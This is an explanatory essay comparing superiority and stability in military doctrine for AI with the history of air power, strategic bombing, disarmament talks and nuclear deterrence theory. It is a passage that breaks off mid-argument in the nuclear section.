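# Superiority or stability: military doctrine for AI compared with air power, space and cyberspace

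## What militaries mean by a domain, by superiority and by stability

Military doctrine is the set of principles that armed forces teach their officers and follow when they plan and fight. Over the past century the major powers have had to write new doctrine for aircraft, then satellites, then computer networks, and they are now having to do so for artificial intelligence (AI). Each time, governments have had to decide whether to seek superiority or stability. Superiority means enough control of the new arena to operate there without serious interference from the enemy. Stability is a balance in which no side gains by attacking first or by rushing to build more weapons. Most governments have pursued some of each and have changed course more than once.

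The vocabulary is largely American, and it changes. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported that the US government has used "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" since November 2026, although some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. Nearly all existing doctrine predates the change and uses "AI".

### What makes an arena a domain

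A domain is an arena of military operations with its own forces, its own doctrine and usually its own command. Armed forces now commonly count five: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace (computer networks and the data on them). According to The Strategy Bridge's *Cyberspace is an Analogy, Not a Domain*, the term entered US usage with *Joint Vision 2020*, a Pentagon planning document from 2000 whose drafters left it undefined and set it beside the slogan "full spectrum dominance". *Qualifying the Information Sphere as a Domain*, an article in the *Journal of Information Warfare*, reported that neither the US Defense Department nor NATO had an official definition, and proposed six criteria. The list of domains also varies. Davis's *The New Deterrent*, an article in the US Air Force's own magazine, gave the fifth domain as information and included AI in it.

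The US Army's 2022 field manual on operations, FM 3-0, defines a domain as a physically defined part of the environment in which forces operate, one that requires its own set of fighting skills and capabilities.

Labelling an environment a domain has practical consequences in the American military because the services divide their work by environment. According to *Cyberspace Domain*, a US military research paper, the Air Force exists to win superiority in the air and space, the Navy at sea and the Army on land. A new domain therefore starts a contest over which service owns it, and the owner gets money, posts and a promotion path. Cyberspace went through this process in about five years. The Air Force added cyberspace to its mission statement in December 2005 and set up its own provisional Cyber Command in November 2006. In September 2007, according to Butler's *Refocusing Cyber Warfare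 Thought* (2013), more than 65 specialists met at the Air Force Academy to plan how to train cyber officers and build up the force. In 2010 the Defense Department founded US Cyber Command, which serves all the services. *Understanding and countering cyber threats*, published by Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, treats that founding as proof that Washington sees cyberspace as a place to fight wars.

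A 2012 article on RealClearWorld described a military establishment "busy competing over who should get what share of the fight". The domain label is therefore valuable to the people who win it, whether or not it is accurate. It also bears on the choice between superiority and stability, since officers whose careers depend on an arena will tend to ask for the means to win there. US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, is an exception because its main task is deterrence.

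### Whether AI qualifies

As of December 2026, no government appears to have formally declared AI a warfighting domain. Diplomats do speak of "AI in the military domain", and a series of international summits on responsible use has those words in its title, but there "domain" means military affairs as opposed to civilian ones.

The best objections to the label come from the older argument over cyberspace. Advocates had called cyberspace the new high ground of war because it runs through all the other domains, so that soldiers, sailors and pilots would be badly handicapped without it. Martin Libicki, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Pentagon, disagreed with that conclusion. Libicki (2012), in *Cyberspace Is Not a Warfighting Domain*, mocked the idea of "the one domain to rule them all". Unlike a hill, cyberspace was built by people, and its owners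 can rebuild it, for example by closing a security hole they find in a network. Each side also has its own networks and can have full use of them while the other side has full use of its own, which makes "superiority" a strange thing to seek there. Libicki worried that the label would lead officers to focus on defending a domain when they ought to ask whether their missions would still work under attack.

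Squadron Leader Paul Withers noted in the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review* that classifying cyberspace as a domain is controversial because it lacks the explicit physical properties of land, sea, air and space. A critic at The Strategy Bridge argued that the label is too restrictive for cyber operations.

All of this applies even more strongly to AI. Networks connect the two sides, so one can break into the other's, but AI models are software that each side runs on its own computers, and there is no shared AI arena where the two forces meet. An enemy can attack a model, for instance by painting a vehicle so that the model misreads it or by corrupting the model's training data. But the painted vehicle stands on land and the corrupted data travels over a network, so the attack takes place in a domain that already exists. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in the Third Domain*, Lani Kass,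 who directed the Air Force's cyberspace task force, insisted that cyberspace was a domain, and neither a mission nor an operational method or technique. Her distinction also suggests that AI is not a domain, since it can fairly be described as a method or technique.

In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026), a research fellow at the Pentagon's National Defense University, proposes that the US recognise "decision-space" as a warfighting domain. Decision-space is the contest over which options each commander sees and how quickly each commits to one. A force with better AI can filter information, line up its options and act sooner, leaving the enemy with few responses, all of them predictable. Annett argues that formal recognition would make planners concentrate more on the quality of decisions and on controlling escalation (a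 rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict), and less on the performance of ships and aircraft alone. This is a reasonable argument about what institutions pay attention to, but a weaker one for calling decision-space a domain. Like AI, decision-space has no location, and commanders were trying to out-think and outpace each other in every domain long before they had computers. The proposal is not US policy.

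Official documents treat AI more plainly, as a capability that forces use everywhere. The U.S. Air Force published its Doctrine Note 25-1, *Artificial Intelligence*, in 2025. According to the service's *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting*, the note gives guidance on integrating AI "across the service's core missions" and covers the promise and risks of machine learning, autonomous systems and advanced analytics in air operations. It does not create a new domain. An Australian defence paper, *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, likewise starts from two traits of AI, that it is very good at finding things and that an enemy can fool it, and works out how they would affect existing ideas about fighting at sea, on land and in the air. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, also fits this view. NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate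 AI Use for National Security* (2026) quotes the president on speeding up the use of AI "across intelligence and warfighting domains".

Under these definitions, AI is better described as a capability than as a domain. Militaries are nonetheless creating institutions for it without calling it a domain. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be its twelfth combatant command and have a component in each service (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

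### Superiority, supremacy and dominance

Joint doctrine, which the American services share, defines air superiority as enough control of the air for a force to carry out its operations at a given time and place without prohibitive interference from enemy aircraft and missiles. This requires less than the word suggests, since a force might hold superiority above a river crossing for six hours and lose it by evening. It may also lose some aircraft, so long as the losses do not stop the operation. Air supremacy is the stronger condition, in which the enemy cannot interfere effectively anywhere in the area of operations. The joint definitions of space superiority and cyberspace superiority are modeled on that of air superiority and follow its wording, with the threats changed.

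The term "superiority" fits some domains better than others. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US services, concluded that permanent global superiority in cyberspace was impossible and that even local superiority might be impractical. *Superiority in Cyberspace Will Remain Elusive* (Aftergood, 2018) lists their reasons, including that private companies own large parts of the networks, that many states and other groups operate there, and that entry costs little.

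Dominance is a looser word that appears more often in strategy papers than in field manuals. It means a lasting lead so large that rivals cannot effectively contest it. The word "overmatch" also appears in US documents with this meaning. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, subtitled its 2026 AI strategy "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" and based it on an executive order that makes global AI dominance national policy.

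The difference between superiority and dominance matters a good deal for AI. Superiority is a condition in battle that lapses when the battle moves on, while dominance is a peacetime relation between states, which rivals can see coming and have years to respond to. If AI is not a place, nobody can hold AI superiority in the way an air force holds air superiority, because there is nothing to control. A state can, however, have a lead over its rivals, through better models, more computing power and faster adoption. This may be part of the reason American writing on AI shifts so readily from "superiority" to "dominance".

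### Stability and the security dilemma

Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability exists when no side gains by striking first, and arms-race stability exists when no side gains by rushing to build more weapons. Both ideas developed in nuclear strategy, where the central question was whether a surprise attack could destroy enough of the enemy's weapons to prevent retaliation.

Both are shaped by the security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its classic treatment in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which uses the British navy before the First World War as one example. Britain depended on imports and needed a fleet strong enough to keep the shipping lanes open. Such a fleet could also raid any coast, cut off any rival's trade and isolate its colonies.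 Germany had reason to fear it whatever the British intended, and when Germany built its own navy, Britain saw it as a weapon aimed at Britain.

Jervis then asked when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild, and found that it depends on two variables.

Stability depends partly on whether the offence or the defence has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. The relative cost of attack and defence governs arms races. Suppose a state can offset each dollar a rival spends on attacking forces with fifty cents of defence. If the rival adds $100 million, the state answers with $50 million, the rival makes up its own small loss of security with $25 million, and the increases shrink until they total $200 million. If offsetting each dollar takes $1.50, the increases grow from $100 million to $150 million to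 $225 million and continue without limit. (The figures are only an illustration; the reasoning is Jervis's.) Crises depend on whether it is better to attack first or wait. If attacking is better with the forces that exist today, each government fears that the other will strike first and knows that the other has the same fear, so even a government that wants peace has a reason to start the war. If waiting is better, each can strengthen its defences without alarming the other.

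The other variable is whether weapons that protect a state differ from weapons that threaten its neighbours. If they do, a state can make itself safer without alarming anyone. Fortresses, for example, cannot be moved to attack a neighbour. Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbours used, which made it harder to supply an army attacking in either direction. Peaceful states can also recognise one another by what they buy, get warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons, and agree to ban those weapons.

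Sceptics have long doubted the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, remarked that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Jervis conceded that no clean definition exists and that many weapons cannot be classified, but held that some cases are clear. He asked whether a state would need a weapon if its opponent had none. In 1940 French tanks, properly used, could have stopped the German ones. But France would not have needed tanks if Germany had had none, whereas Germany would have needed them even if France had had none, because only tanks could break the French line.

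Combining the two variables gives four worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Arms races are likely and crises turn into wars. Closest case: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it. | A security dilemma, but a mild one. Peaceful states can usually find compatible policies. Most of history. | 
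| **Offensive and defensive weapons differ** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states get warning of it. | Doubly stable. Nuclear case: both sides rely on missile submarines that the other cannot find. |

Europe's leaders before 1914 thought that attack had a great advantage. They were wrong, as trenches and machine guns soon showed. Jervis argues that the doubly stable world was available to them in the first decade of the twentieth century if they had understood their own technology. Governments act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defence. Nobody can yet say with confidence which of the two AI favours, so government decisions about AI are also likely to depend heavily on belief.

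AI's row is easier to identify. It belongs in the top row, where the dilemma operates either strongly or weakly, because the same software can spot an advancing column for a defender or pick out targets for an attacker. An outsider cannot judge the software's purpose by looking at it, whereas an analyst can count missile silos in satellite images.

States that cannot tell each other's weapons apart can still make each other's behaviour easier to interpret. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that reduces the chance of misreading a rival without limiting any weapon. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, so that neither would mistake a test for the start of a war. Such measures are meant to prevent inadvertent escalation, in which a government acts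 deliberately but does not foresee that the other side will treat the act as a reason to go further.

### The case for each course

The argument for superiority begins with deterrence. A government that expects to lose will usually not attack, and if it does, the stronger side wins sooner and loses fewer of its own people. Restraint is safe only when others also practise it, and no government can bind its successors, so a peaceful rival today may be dangerous in ten years. Jervis worried about arms races more than most, yet he supplies the best evidence against relying on restraint. After 1918 Britain and France concluded that the war had been an avoidable mistake and adopted a relaxed, unthreatening posture. A Germany content with its borders could have felt quite safe, but Hitler's Germany wanted to change them and used the time to look for a way through British and French defences.

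Advocates of superiority add that rivals will race anyway. That is sometimes true, but it can also be an unexamined assumption. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Its author ranked three outcomes: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build and the two lines cancel out at considerable expense. He recommended building. Jervis noticed that the memorandum never mentions a fourth outcome, that neither side builds.

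The argument for stability is that superiority is often unattainable, because the rival's response cancels it, and that seeking it can cause a war neither side wants. In the summer of 1914, each continental power believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain an irreversible lead. War might have come anyway, but the hurry to move first left less time to negotiate. Stability is also cheap. Once both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and still retaliate, neither had a purely military reason to match every missile the other added. Jervis reckoned in 1978 that the United States was spending less than one per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack.

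Whether a state should seek superiority or stability depends largely on what its rival wants. A policy of balance may only give time to a government bent on conquest, while a drive for superiority confirms the fears of a frightened one. A rival's aims are hard to judge from its weapons, because a heavily armed state may be an aggressor or merely insecure. Jervis argues that an insecure state will disarm somewhat if others conciliate it and arm further if they confront it.

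A state can seek superiority with some of its forces and stability with others. During the Cold War the US Navy wanted to be able to sink Soviet submarines that threatened the Atlantic shipping lanes, which was a plan for superiority in a conventional war. It also had a reason to leave alone the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles, because Moscow's confidence in them made a first strike less tempting to both sides. Jervis thought it would be "difficult but not impossible" to build a force that could protect the shipping lanes without threatening the missile submarines, and suggested that Washington might even accept a weaker conventional force to reassure Moscow. AI will probably make that separation harder, because software that can pick a submarine's sound out of ocean noise will work on both kinds.

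## Air power to 1945: command of the air and the failed attempts to limit bombers

Aircraft gave armed forces their first wholly new domain in modern times, and the early theorists of air war made superiority in the air their highest priority. They believed nothing could stop a bomber in flight, so a country could protect itself only by destroying the enemy's bombers before they took off. That belief shaped budgets, diplomacy and war plans for twenty years, but much of it turned out to be wrong.

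### Why the bomber seemed unstoppable

Giulio Douhet, an Italian officer who had commanded one of the first army air units, gave the theory its fullest form. During the First World War he urged Italy to send 500 bombers against Austrian cities. The army refused, and later imprisoned him for a year for criticising its leaders. *The Command of the Air* (Douhet, 1921) defined command of the air as the ability to stop the enemy from flying while remaining able to fly oneself. This is closer to what is now called air supremacy than to air superiority.

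Douhet's argument began with ground warfare, where better guns had helped the defender. Suppose attackers need one minute to cross open ground to a trench held by one man. If he can fire one shot a minute, two attackers can take the trench, but if he can fire thirty, it takes thirty-one. He argued that aircraft reversed this advantage, because the attacker picks the target and the defender has to guard all of them. If an enemy air force can reach twenty cities, the defender needs a force as large as the enemy's at each one, or twenty times as many aircraft, which he thought absurd. He compared air defence to villagers who wait on their doorsteps with clubs for a mad dog when they should track it to its lair.

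Douhet also thought that ten aircraft carrying two tons of bombs each would destroy everything in a circle 500 metres across, and that a fleet of 1,000 could wreck fifty such areas a day with a mixture of explosives, incendiaries and poison gas. Richard Kohn and Joseph Harahan, the historians who introduced a 1983 edition of Douhet, judged that he vastly overestimated what a ton of bombs would destroy. The twenty-to-one calculation also has a weakness, because it holds only if nobody knows where the bombers are going until they arrive, so that each city's fighters have to stay where they are. That was a fair assumption in 1918, when fighters that were not already in the air could seldom climb in time to intercept.

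Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force (RAF) through the 1920s, reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning. He held that the effect of bombing on morale outweighed the physical damage by twenty to one, a ratio for which he had no real evidence. He argued that bombers could attack factories and transport without first defeating the enemy's air force, because the enemy would have to pull back its own aircraft to defend them.

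In the United States, Brigadier General William Mitchell's bombers sank a captured German battleship in a test in 1921. The Army court-martialled him four years later for publicly attacking its leaders. Like Douhet, he wanted an independent air force, but he gave fighters a much larger role. Instructors at the US Air Corps Tactical School, where the next generation of American air commanders studied, circulated extracts from Douhet in the early 1930s but dropped his plan to terrorise cities. They taught that an industrial economy depends on a few essentials, such as electric power, transport and oil, and that bombers flying high in daylight could hit them precisely. They also taught that bombers in tight formation, with guns pointing in every direction, would need no escort. Claire Chennault, who taught fighter tactics at the school, disputed this but lost the argument.

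If defenders cannot stop bombers in the air, but an attacker can destroy them on their airfields, each side has a strong reason to strike first. In *A Fear for the Future*, a speech to the House of Commons in November 1932, Stanley Baldwin, the dominant figure in Britain's coalition government, warned the man in the street that "the bomber will always get through" (Baldwin, 1932). He said that any town within reach of an airfield could be bombed in the first five minutes of a war, and that "the only defence is in offence", which meant killing the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed one's own. This was Jervis's doubly dangerous world, because attack had the advantage and a bomber built to retaliate looked exactly like one built for a surprise attack.

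### Early rules: The Hague, 1899 to 1923

Governments began trying to limit air attack before aircraft could do much of it. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, they banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. William Crozier, the American delegate behind the time limit, argued that better aircraft might one day bomb accurately and so shorten wars. A second conference in 1907 renewed the ban until a third conference, which never met. By then airships could be steered, and Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not sign. The ban applied only if every country in a war had accepted it, so it had no force in 1914.

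After the war, lawyers from six countries, including Britain, France, Japan and the United States, met at The Hague again and in early 1923 produced draft rules of air warfare. The draft prohibited bombing meant to terrorise civilians. It allowed attacks only on military objectives: forces, military works and depots, important arms factories, and transport lines in military use. Crews were not to attack even these if doing so meant bombing civilians indiscriminately. No government ratified the rules. They would have forbidden most of what Douhet recommended, and air forces planning around bombers had little wish for them to become law.

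### Why Geneva failed

The most serious attempt to limit bombers began in February 1932, when the League of Nations opened a general disarmament conference in Geneva. Despite his gloomy speech, Baldwin wanted air forces abolished if possible. In July the delegates resolved to prohibit air attack on civilians absolutely and to abolish all bombing from the air, but abolishing bombing depended on agreement about how to make it effective. In his progress report that autumn, *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* (1932), Salvador de Madariaga recorded that the air experts had failed to agree on which aircraft were offensive. He warned that without limits on bombing itself, the ban on attacking civilians would remain "purely theoretical".

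The hardest technical problem was that airliners could be converted into bombers. The French delegation argued in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) that a civil aircraft needed only weapons to become a military one. If every country scrapped its bombers, the country with the most airliners would have the strongest bomber force. Deeper cuts would make this problem worse, because a hundred converted airliners would matter much more against a country with no bombers than against one with a thousand.

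France proposed that only International Air Transport Unions, supervised by the League, could own transport aircraft above a certain size. An assembly of member states would decide which routes to open, international companies would fly them, and the unions would share out aircraft orders among the members' factories. The League could requisition the whole fleet at any time, and governments would promise not to seize it. Nations could keep smaller civil aircraft. However, France left the size limit blank and admitted that limiting weight might not be enough and that engine power might need a limit too.

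In February 1933 Anthony Eden, speaking for Britain, supported international control of aviation, saying that unregulated air development would bring "stark tragedy". The American delegate replied that his country's geographical position made such control neither feasible nor desirable, according to *Regulation of Aviation*, a newspaper report of the session. The United States relied on aircraft to cross a continent and was unlikely to let a committee in Geneva control its airlines.

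The fear of converted airliners was somewhat exaggerated but not baseless. As Airminded (2006), a historian's blog on air power, points out, airliners were generally too slow by the late 1930s to survive against fighters. But the German aircraft that bombed the Spanish town of Guernica in 1937 included Junkers 52s, a type that also flew as an airliner, and Germany presented its Heinkel 111 bomber to the public as a passenger aircraft. Aircraft parts raised the same difficulty. Time reported that Britain had sold Germany 80 aircraft engines, and that the French embassy got a curt reply when it suggested they might power bombers.

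Britain caused a separate quarrel by insisting on keeping bombers for "police purposes" in remote regions. Since the 1920s the RAF had controlled Iraq and parts of the Middle East and the Indian frontier from the air, more cheaply than the army could with soldiers. Lord Londonderry, the air minister, also had the future of his service in mind. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard (1935), he called the bomber the weapon to which the air force "owes its separate existence". The British draft treaty of March 1933 kept the exemption. That May, *War from Air* reported from Geneva that delegates had responded with sarcasm, asking why remote regions should enjoy fruits of civilisation that people nearer the capital were to go without.

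Critics later blamed the conference's collapse on this reservation, which damaged Britain's credibility, but the main cause was the conflict between France and Germany. Germany demanded equal rights, and France would not disarm without guarantees of help that Britain and the United States refused to give. Davies (2004), in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*, disputes the traditional view that France was the chief obstacle and shows that France gave up more than any other power. By June 1933 it had dropped its demand for guarantees and was willing to cut its army to 200,000 men and destroy its heavy weapons. Its one remaining condition was a four-year trial of the inspection system before any reductions. London and Washington accepted this in September, and on 14 October Hitler's government walked out. The conference adjourned for good in June 1934.

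France had good reason to insist on the trial. The Versailles treaty had banned all German military aircraft, and a total ban should be the easiest kind of limit to check, yet French intelligence knew that Germany was training military pilots in the Soviet Union. The naval treaties of the same period did better for a while, partly because nobody can hide a battleship or pass it off as a liner. Even if Germany had stayed in the talks, governments would still have had to agree on who could own airliners and on giving inspectors access to aircraft factories.

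### Britain's turn to parity

The failure to agree on limits left Britain behind in bomber development. Its government had proposed a limit of three tons on the unladen weight of military aircraft, so the Air Ministry postponed designing new heavy bombers, which would have weighed nearly twice that. It resumed the work only in the summer of 1934. Londonderry said the following year that Britain was "admittedly backward" in heavy and medium bombers.

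Baldwin promised in March 1934 that Britain would not be inferior in the air to any country within striking distance. *It's that quote again — II* (Airminded, 2019) shows that he and Labour both still believed that the bomber would get through. Baldwin concluded that Britain needed as many aircraft as its strongest neighbour, while Labour thought air armaments were futile.

Parity (equal numbers) was hard to pursue as a stable middle course because nobody could agree on the numbers. In March 1935 Hitler told the British foreign secretary that Germany had already reached it, with 800 to 850 first-line aircraft. Londonderry suspected the figure included aircraft Britain would have counted as reserves. One peer said he had heard estimates from 600 to 10,000. Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the Commons that the German air force would be three to four times as strong as Britain's by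 the end of the year. In a note to the speech, reproduced by the International Churchill Society (1935), the editor concedes that this was too pessimistic. Londonderry decided to accept Hitler's claim at face value and announced that the home air force would grow from 580 first-line aircraft to 1,500 by the end of March 1937. Labour's spokesman answered that "if we go up, Hitler goes up, and then we go up again".

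Equal numbers would not have removed the temptation to strike first either. Two equal bomber forces that can each destroy the other on the ground have more reason to strike first than two unequal ones that can both survive an attack. Lord Lloyd, who opened the debate, had a better idea. He asked what the government was spending on research into air defence, and called a working defence "a far more practicable form of disarmament" than the schemes on offer. Londonderry mentioned a small committee of scientists and said little else. He had reason to be discreet, because three months earlier, in February 1935, the physicist Robert Watson-Watt had shown that an aircraft reflects radio waves strongly enough for a ground receiver to detect it. In late 1937 the government stopped trying to match Germany's bombers and gave priority to fighters, partly because they were cheaper.

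### How the war tested the theory

By 1940 a chain of radar stations along the British coast could pick up German formations while they were still over the Channel or France. Observers tracked them inland, and controllers sent fighters by radio to meet them. The assumption behind Douhet's calculation no longer held, because controllers knew which city the bombers were heading for and could use one fighter force to cover many cities. Between July and October the Germans lost about 1,900 aircraft and RAF Fighter Command about 1,000. Germany then bombed British cities by night until May 1941 and killed more than 40,000 civilians without breaking the country's will to fight. The American strategist Bernard Brodie later called the Battle of Britain an outright victory for the defence over an attacker following Douhet's precepts.

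American commanders thought their own heavily armed bombers would do better. On 17 August 1943 they sent 376 against an aircraft factory at Regensburg and the centre of German ball-bearing production at Schweinfurt, and lost 60. On 14 October they sent 291 back to Schweinfurt, unescorted for most of the way, and again lost 60, about one in five. At that rate, fewer than one crew in 250 would have completed the 25 missions required before going home. The Americans then stopped flying deep into Germany without escorts.

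The remedy was the escort fighter, which the Tactical School had thought unnecessary. From December 1943 P-51 Mustangs with extra fuel tanks could fly as far as Berlin, and early in 1944 commanders freed them to hunt German fighters instead of staying beside the bombers. The bombers attacked targets that Germany had to defend, which forced its fighters to fight. In the "Big Week" of 20 to 25 February the Americans flew about 3,800 heavy bomber sorties against the German aircraft industry and lost 226 bombers, about 6 per cent. Between January and May Germany lost around 2,260 fighter pilots, nearly as many as it had in service at any one time. On 6 June, the day of the Normandy landings, the Allies flew more than 14,000 sorties and the Germans about 300.

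Douhet was right that an air force should seek command of the air first, but wrong about how to get it. The Allies won it mostly in air combat, by killing experienced pilots faster than Germany could train new ones. German factories built more aircraft in 1944 than in any earlier year.

In November 1944 the US government set up a large team of civilians and officers to study what the bombing had achieved. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) called Allied air power decisive in western Europe and said the attacks on Germany's economy could not have worked without control of the air. But it found no evidence that the attacks on ball bearings, in which many bombers were lost, had measurably reduced essential war production. German morale fell, but people went on working. The most damaging attacks were on transport and on synthetic oil plants, whose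 output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 in September. The unfavourable findings are more credible because the US Army's air arm was campaigning for independence and had a stake in a favourable verdict.

Britain and the United States therefore won air superiority over Germany, but not until the fifth year of the war. By the Survey's count, the Allies dropped 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European air campaign and killed at least 305,000 German civilians. They lost some 40,000 aircraft and nearly 160,000 airmen, about half of them British and half American.

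## Nuclear-armed air and missile forces, 1945 to 2026: from superiority to mutual vulnerability

Air defence in the Second World War worked by attrition. If defenders shoot down one bomber in ten on every raid, only about 35 in a hundred remain after ten raids, and few air forces can bear that. The atomic bomb made this kind of defence almost worthless. If 300 bombers each carried one atomic bomb, a defence that stopped nine in ten would still let 30 through, enough to destroy most of a country's large cities in a day. Douhet's predictions, which the Battle of Britain had discredited, looked far more reasonable after August 1945.

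Over the next 25 years the United States sought nuclear superiority and then largely gave up on it, but it never stopped seeking superiority in conventional air war.

### Massive retaliation

The United States was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and it kept a large lead in warheads afterwards, with more than 18,000 in 1960 to the Soviet Union's roughly 1,600. President Eisenhower's government built its defence policy on that lead. In January 1954 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the country would rely mainly on its capacity to retaliate "by means and at places of our choosing". The policy, which became known as massive retaliation, was cheap because nuclear bombers cost far less than an army large enough to stop the Soviet army in Europe.

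The bombers belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC). Its commander, General Curtis LeMay, thought about them much as Douhet had. Robert Sprague, who reviewed American defences for the White House in 1957, later recalled LeMay telling him that if Soviet bombers gathered for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, LeMay answered that it was his own policy.

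### The basing study

LeMay's plan assumed that Strategic Air Command would move first. In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND where to put its bombers, and Albert Wohlstetter approached the question by treating the bases as targets.

The Air Force planned to keep most of its roughly 1,600 B-47 medium bombers and reconnaissance aircraft on 30 American bases in peacetime and to fly them to some 70 bases overseas once war began. Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) calculated in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* that a Soviet surprise attack with 120 atomic bombs in 1956 would destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers on the ground if warning was inadequate. With adequate warning, crews could fly their aircraft away and losses would fall below 20 per cent. Many American bases lay too close to the edge of the radar network to get that warning. The overseas bases were worse off,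 since five-sixths of them stood within 100 miles of the sea, where submarines could launch missiles at them.

Pulling everything back to the United States would not have solved the problem either, because a B-47 could not fly from there to the Soviet Union and back without refuelling. Tankers could refuel it in the air, but a campaign against Soviet industry would then cost more than three times as much as one that used ground refuelling. Wohlstetter and his colleagues therefore recommended keeping the bombers at home and using the overseas bases only for brief refuelling stops. They also wanted unexplained radar tracks to trigger SAC's evacuation automatically, at a threshold low enough to send the bombers up two or three times a year.

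The Air Force brought many bombers home, although the 1954 report acknowledged that Air Force plans were already moving in that direction. The more lasting change was that analysts now measured a nuclear force by what would survive an enemy attack.

Evacuation could protect the bombers for only a few years. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, warned that by the end of the decade the Soviet Union might have an intercontinental missile, which would arrive with essentially no warning and make the planned defences useless.

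### Striking second

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, Wohlstetter (1958) took the argument to a wider public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which *Foreign Affairs* printed in January 1959. He argued that deterring an attack "means being able to strike back in spite of it", and that owning as many weapons as the enemy does not guarantee this. He was disagreeing with the many politicians and writers who believed that neither side would dare to attack once both had hydrogen bombs.

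He considered a country with ten bombers, each in its own blast-proof shelter, facing a rival with thousands of missiles. He put the chance of any one of them surviving at about one in a million. Adding bombers would not help much. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost around half a billion dollars over five years, and a single Soviet missile costing perhaps $16 million might destroy it. The attacker had a cost advantage of ten to one or better, even allowing for missiles that failed or missed.

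Surviving an attack was only one of six requirements for a retaliatory force. The force also had to operate affordably and safely in peacetime, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the enemy's defences and destroy targets that might be sheltered. Missile submarines were good at surviving, for example, but a commander might not be able to reach them by radio.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary on Wohlstetter's essay of the same name, used the same evidence to argue for superiority. It said that a force which must absorb the first blow has to be "overwhelming — not marginal". Wohlstetter's cost ratio counts against this argument, because if the enemy can destroy ten dollars' worth of bombers with one dollar's worth of missiles, it is cheaper to protect bombers than to buy more.

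Strategists disagreed about how certain retaliation must be to deter an attack. Wohlstetter thought it had to be very certain, because a government facing defeat or revolt might judge a surprise attack the smaller risk, and the Soviet Union had recovered from more than 20 million deaths in the Second World War. McGeorge Bundy, who advised presidents Kennedy and Johnson on national security, later argued that any sane leader would regard one hydrogen bomb on one city as a catastrophe and would not risk it. Events in the early 1960s did not settle the disagreement, because the Soviet missile force that Wohlstetter feared did not yet exist. In September 1961 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 intercontinental missile launchers.

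### Schelling and the fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had worked at RAND, asked how two governments could end up in a war that neither wanted. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) complained that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how a nuclear war might begin. He gave his own answer in "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder with a gun comes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, and may also fear that the other has the same fear. Each then has a reason to shoot first.

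A simplified version of Schelling's reasoning shows why the situation is dangerous. Let F be a country's losses if it strikes first, S its losses if the enemy does, and p the probability that the enemy is about to strike. The expected losses are pS from waiting and F from attacking, so attacking looks better whenever p is greater than F/S. If a first strike would cut a country's deaths from 100 million to 10 million, attacking looks better once the probability of an enemy strike is above 10 per cent. If it would cut them only to 90 million, the threshold is 90 per cent. Each government makes this calculation and knows that the other does too, so suspicion on one side increases suspicion on the other.

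Schelling concluded that protecting weapons does more to prevent war than protecting people. If both sides' forces can survive an attack, striking first has little advantage over striking second, so neither side has reason to hurry. This reverses the intuition behind the Geneva disarmament talks. A missile that can hit only cities is horrible, but it gives the other side no reason to shoot first because it cannot disarm them, whereas a missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles does give them a reason.

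Schelling and Morton Halperin developed this into a programme in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control as all forms of "military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, or less expensive to prepare for. Cutting weapons might serve those aims, but so might adding weapons that were harder to destroy. Cooperation did not need a treaty, because each government could hold back on the understanding that the other would too. Supporters of disarmament disliked a theory that could justify more missiles, while hawks doubted that Moscow wanted stability.

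### A worked exchange

By the end of the 1950s, engineers expected to put missiles in underground concrete silos. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, asked whether large numbers of such missiles on both sides would make deterrence stable. The answer depends on how many warheads each missile carries.

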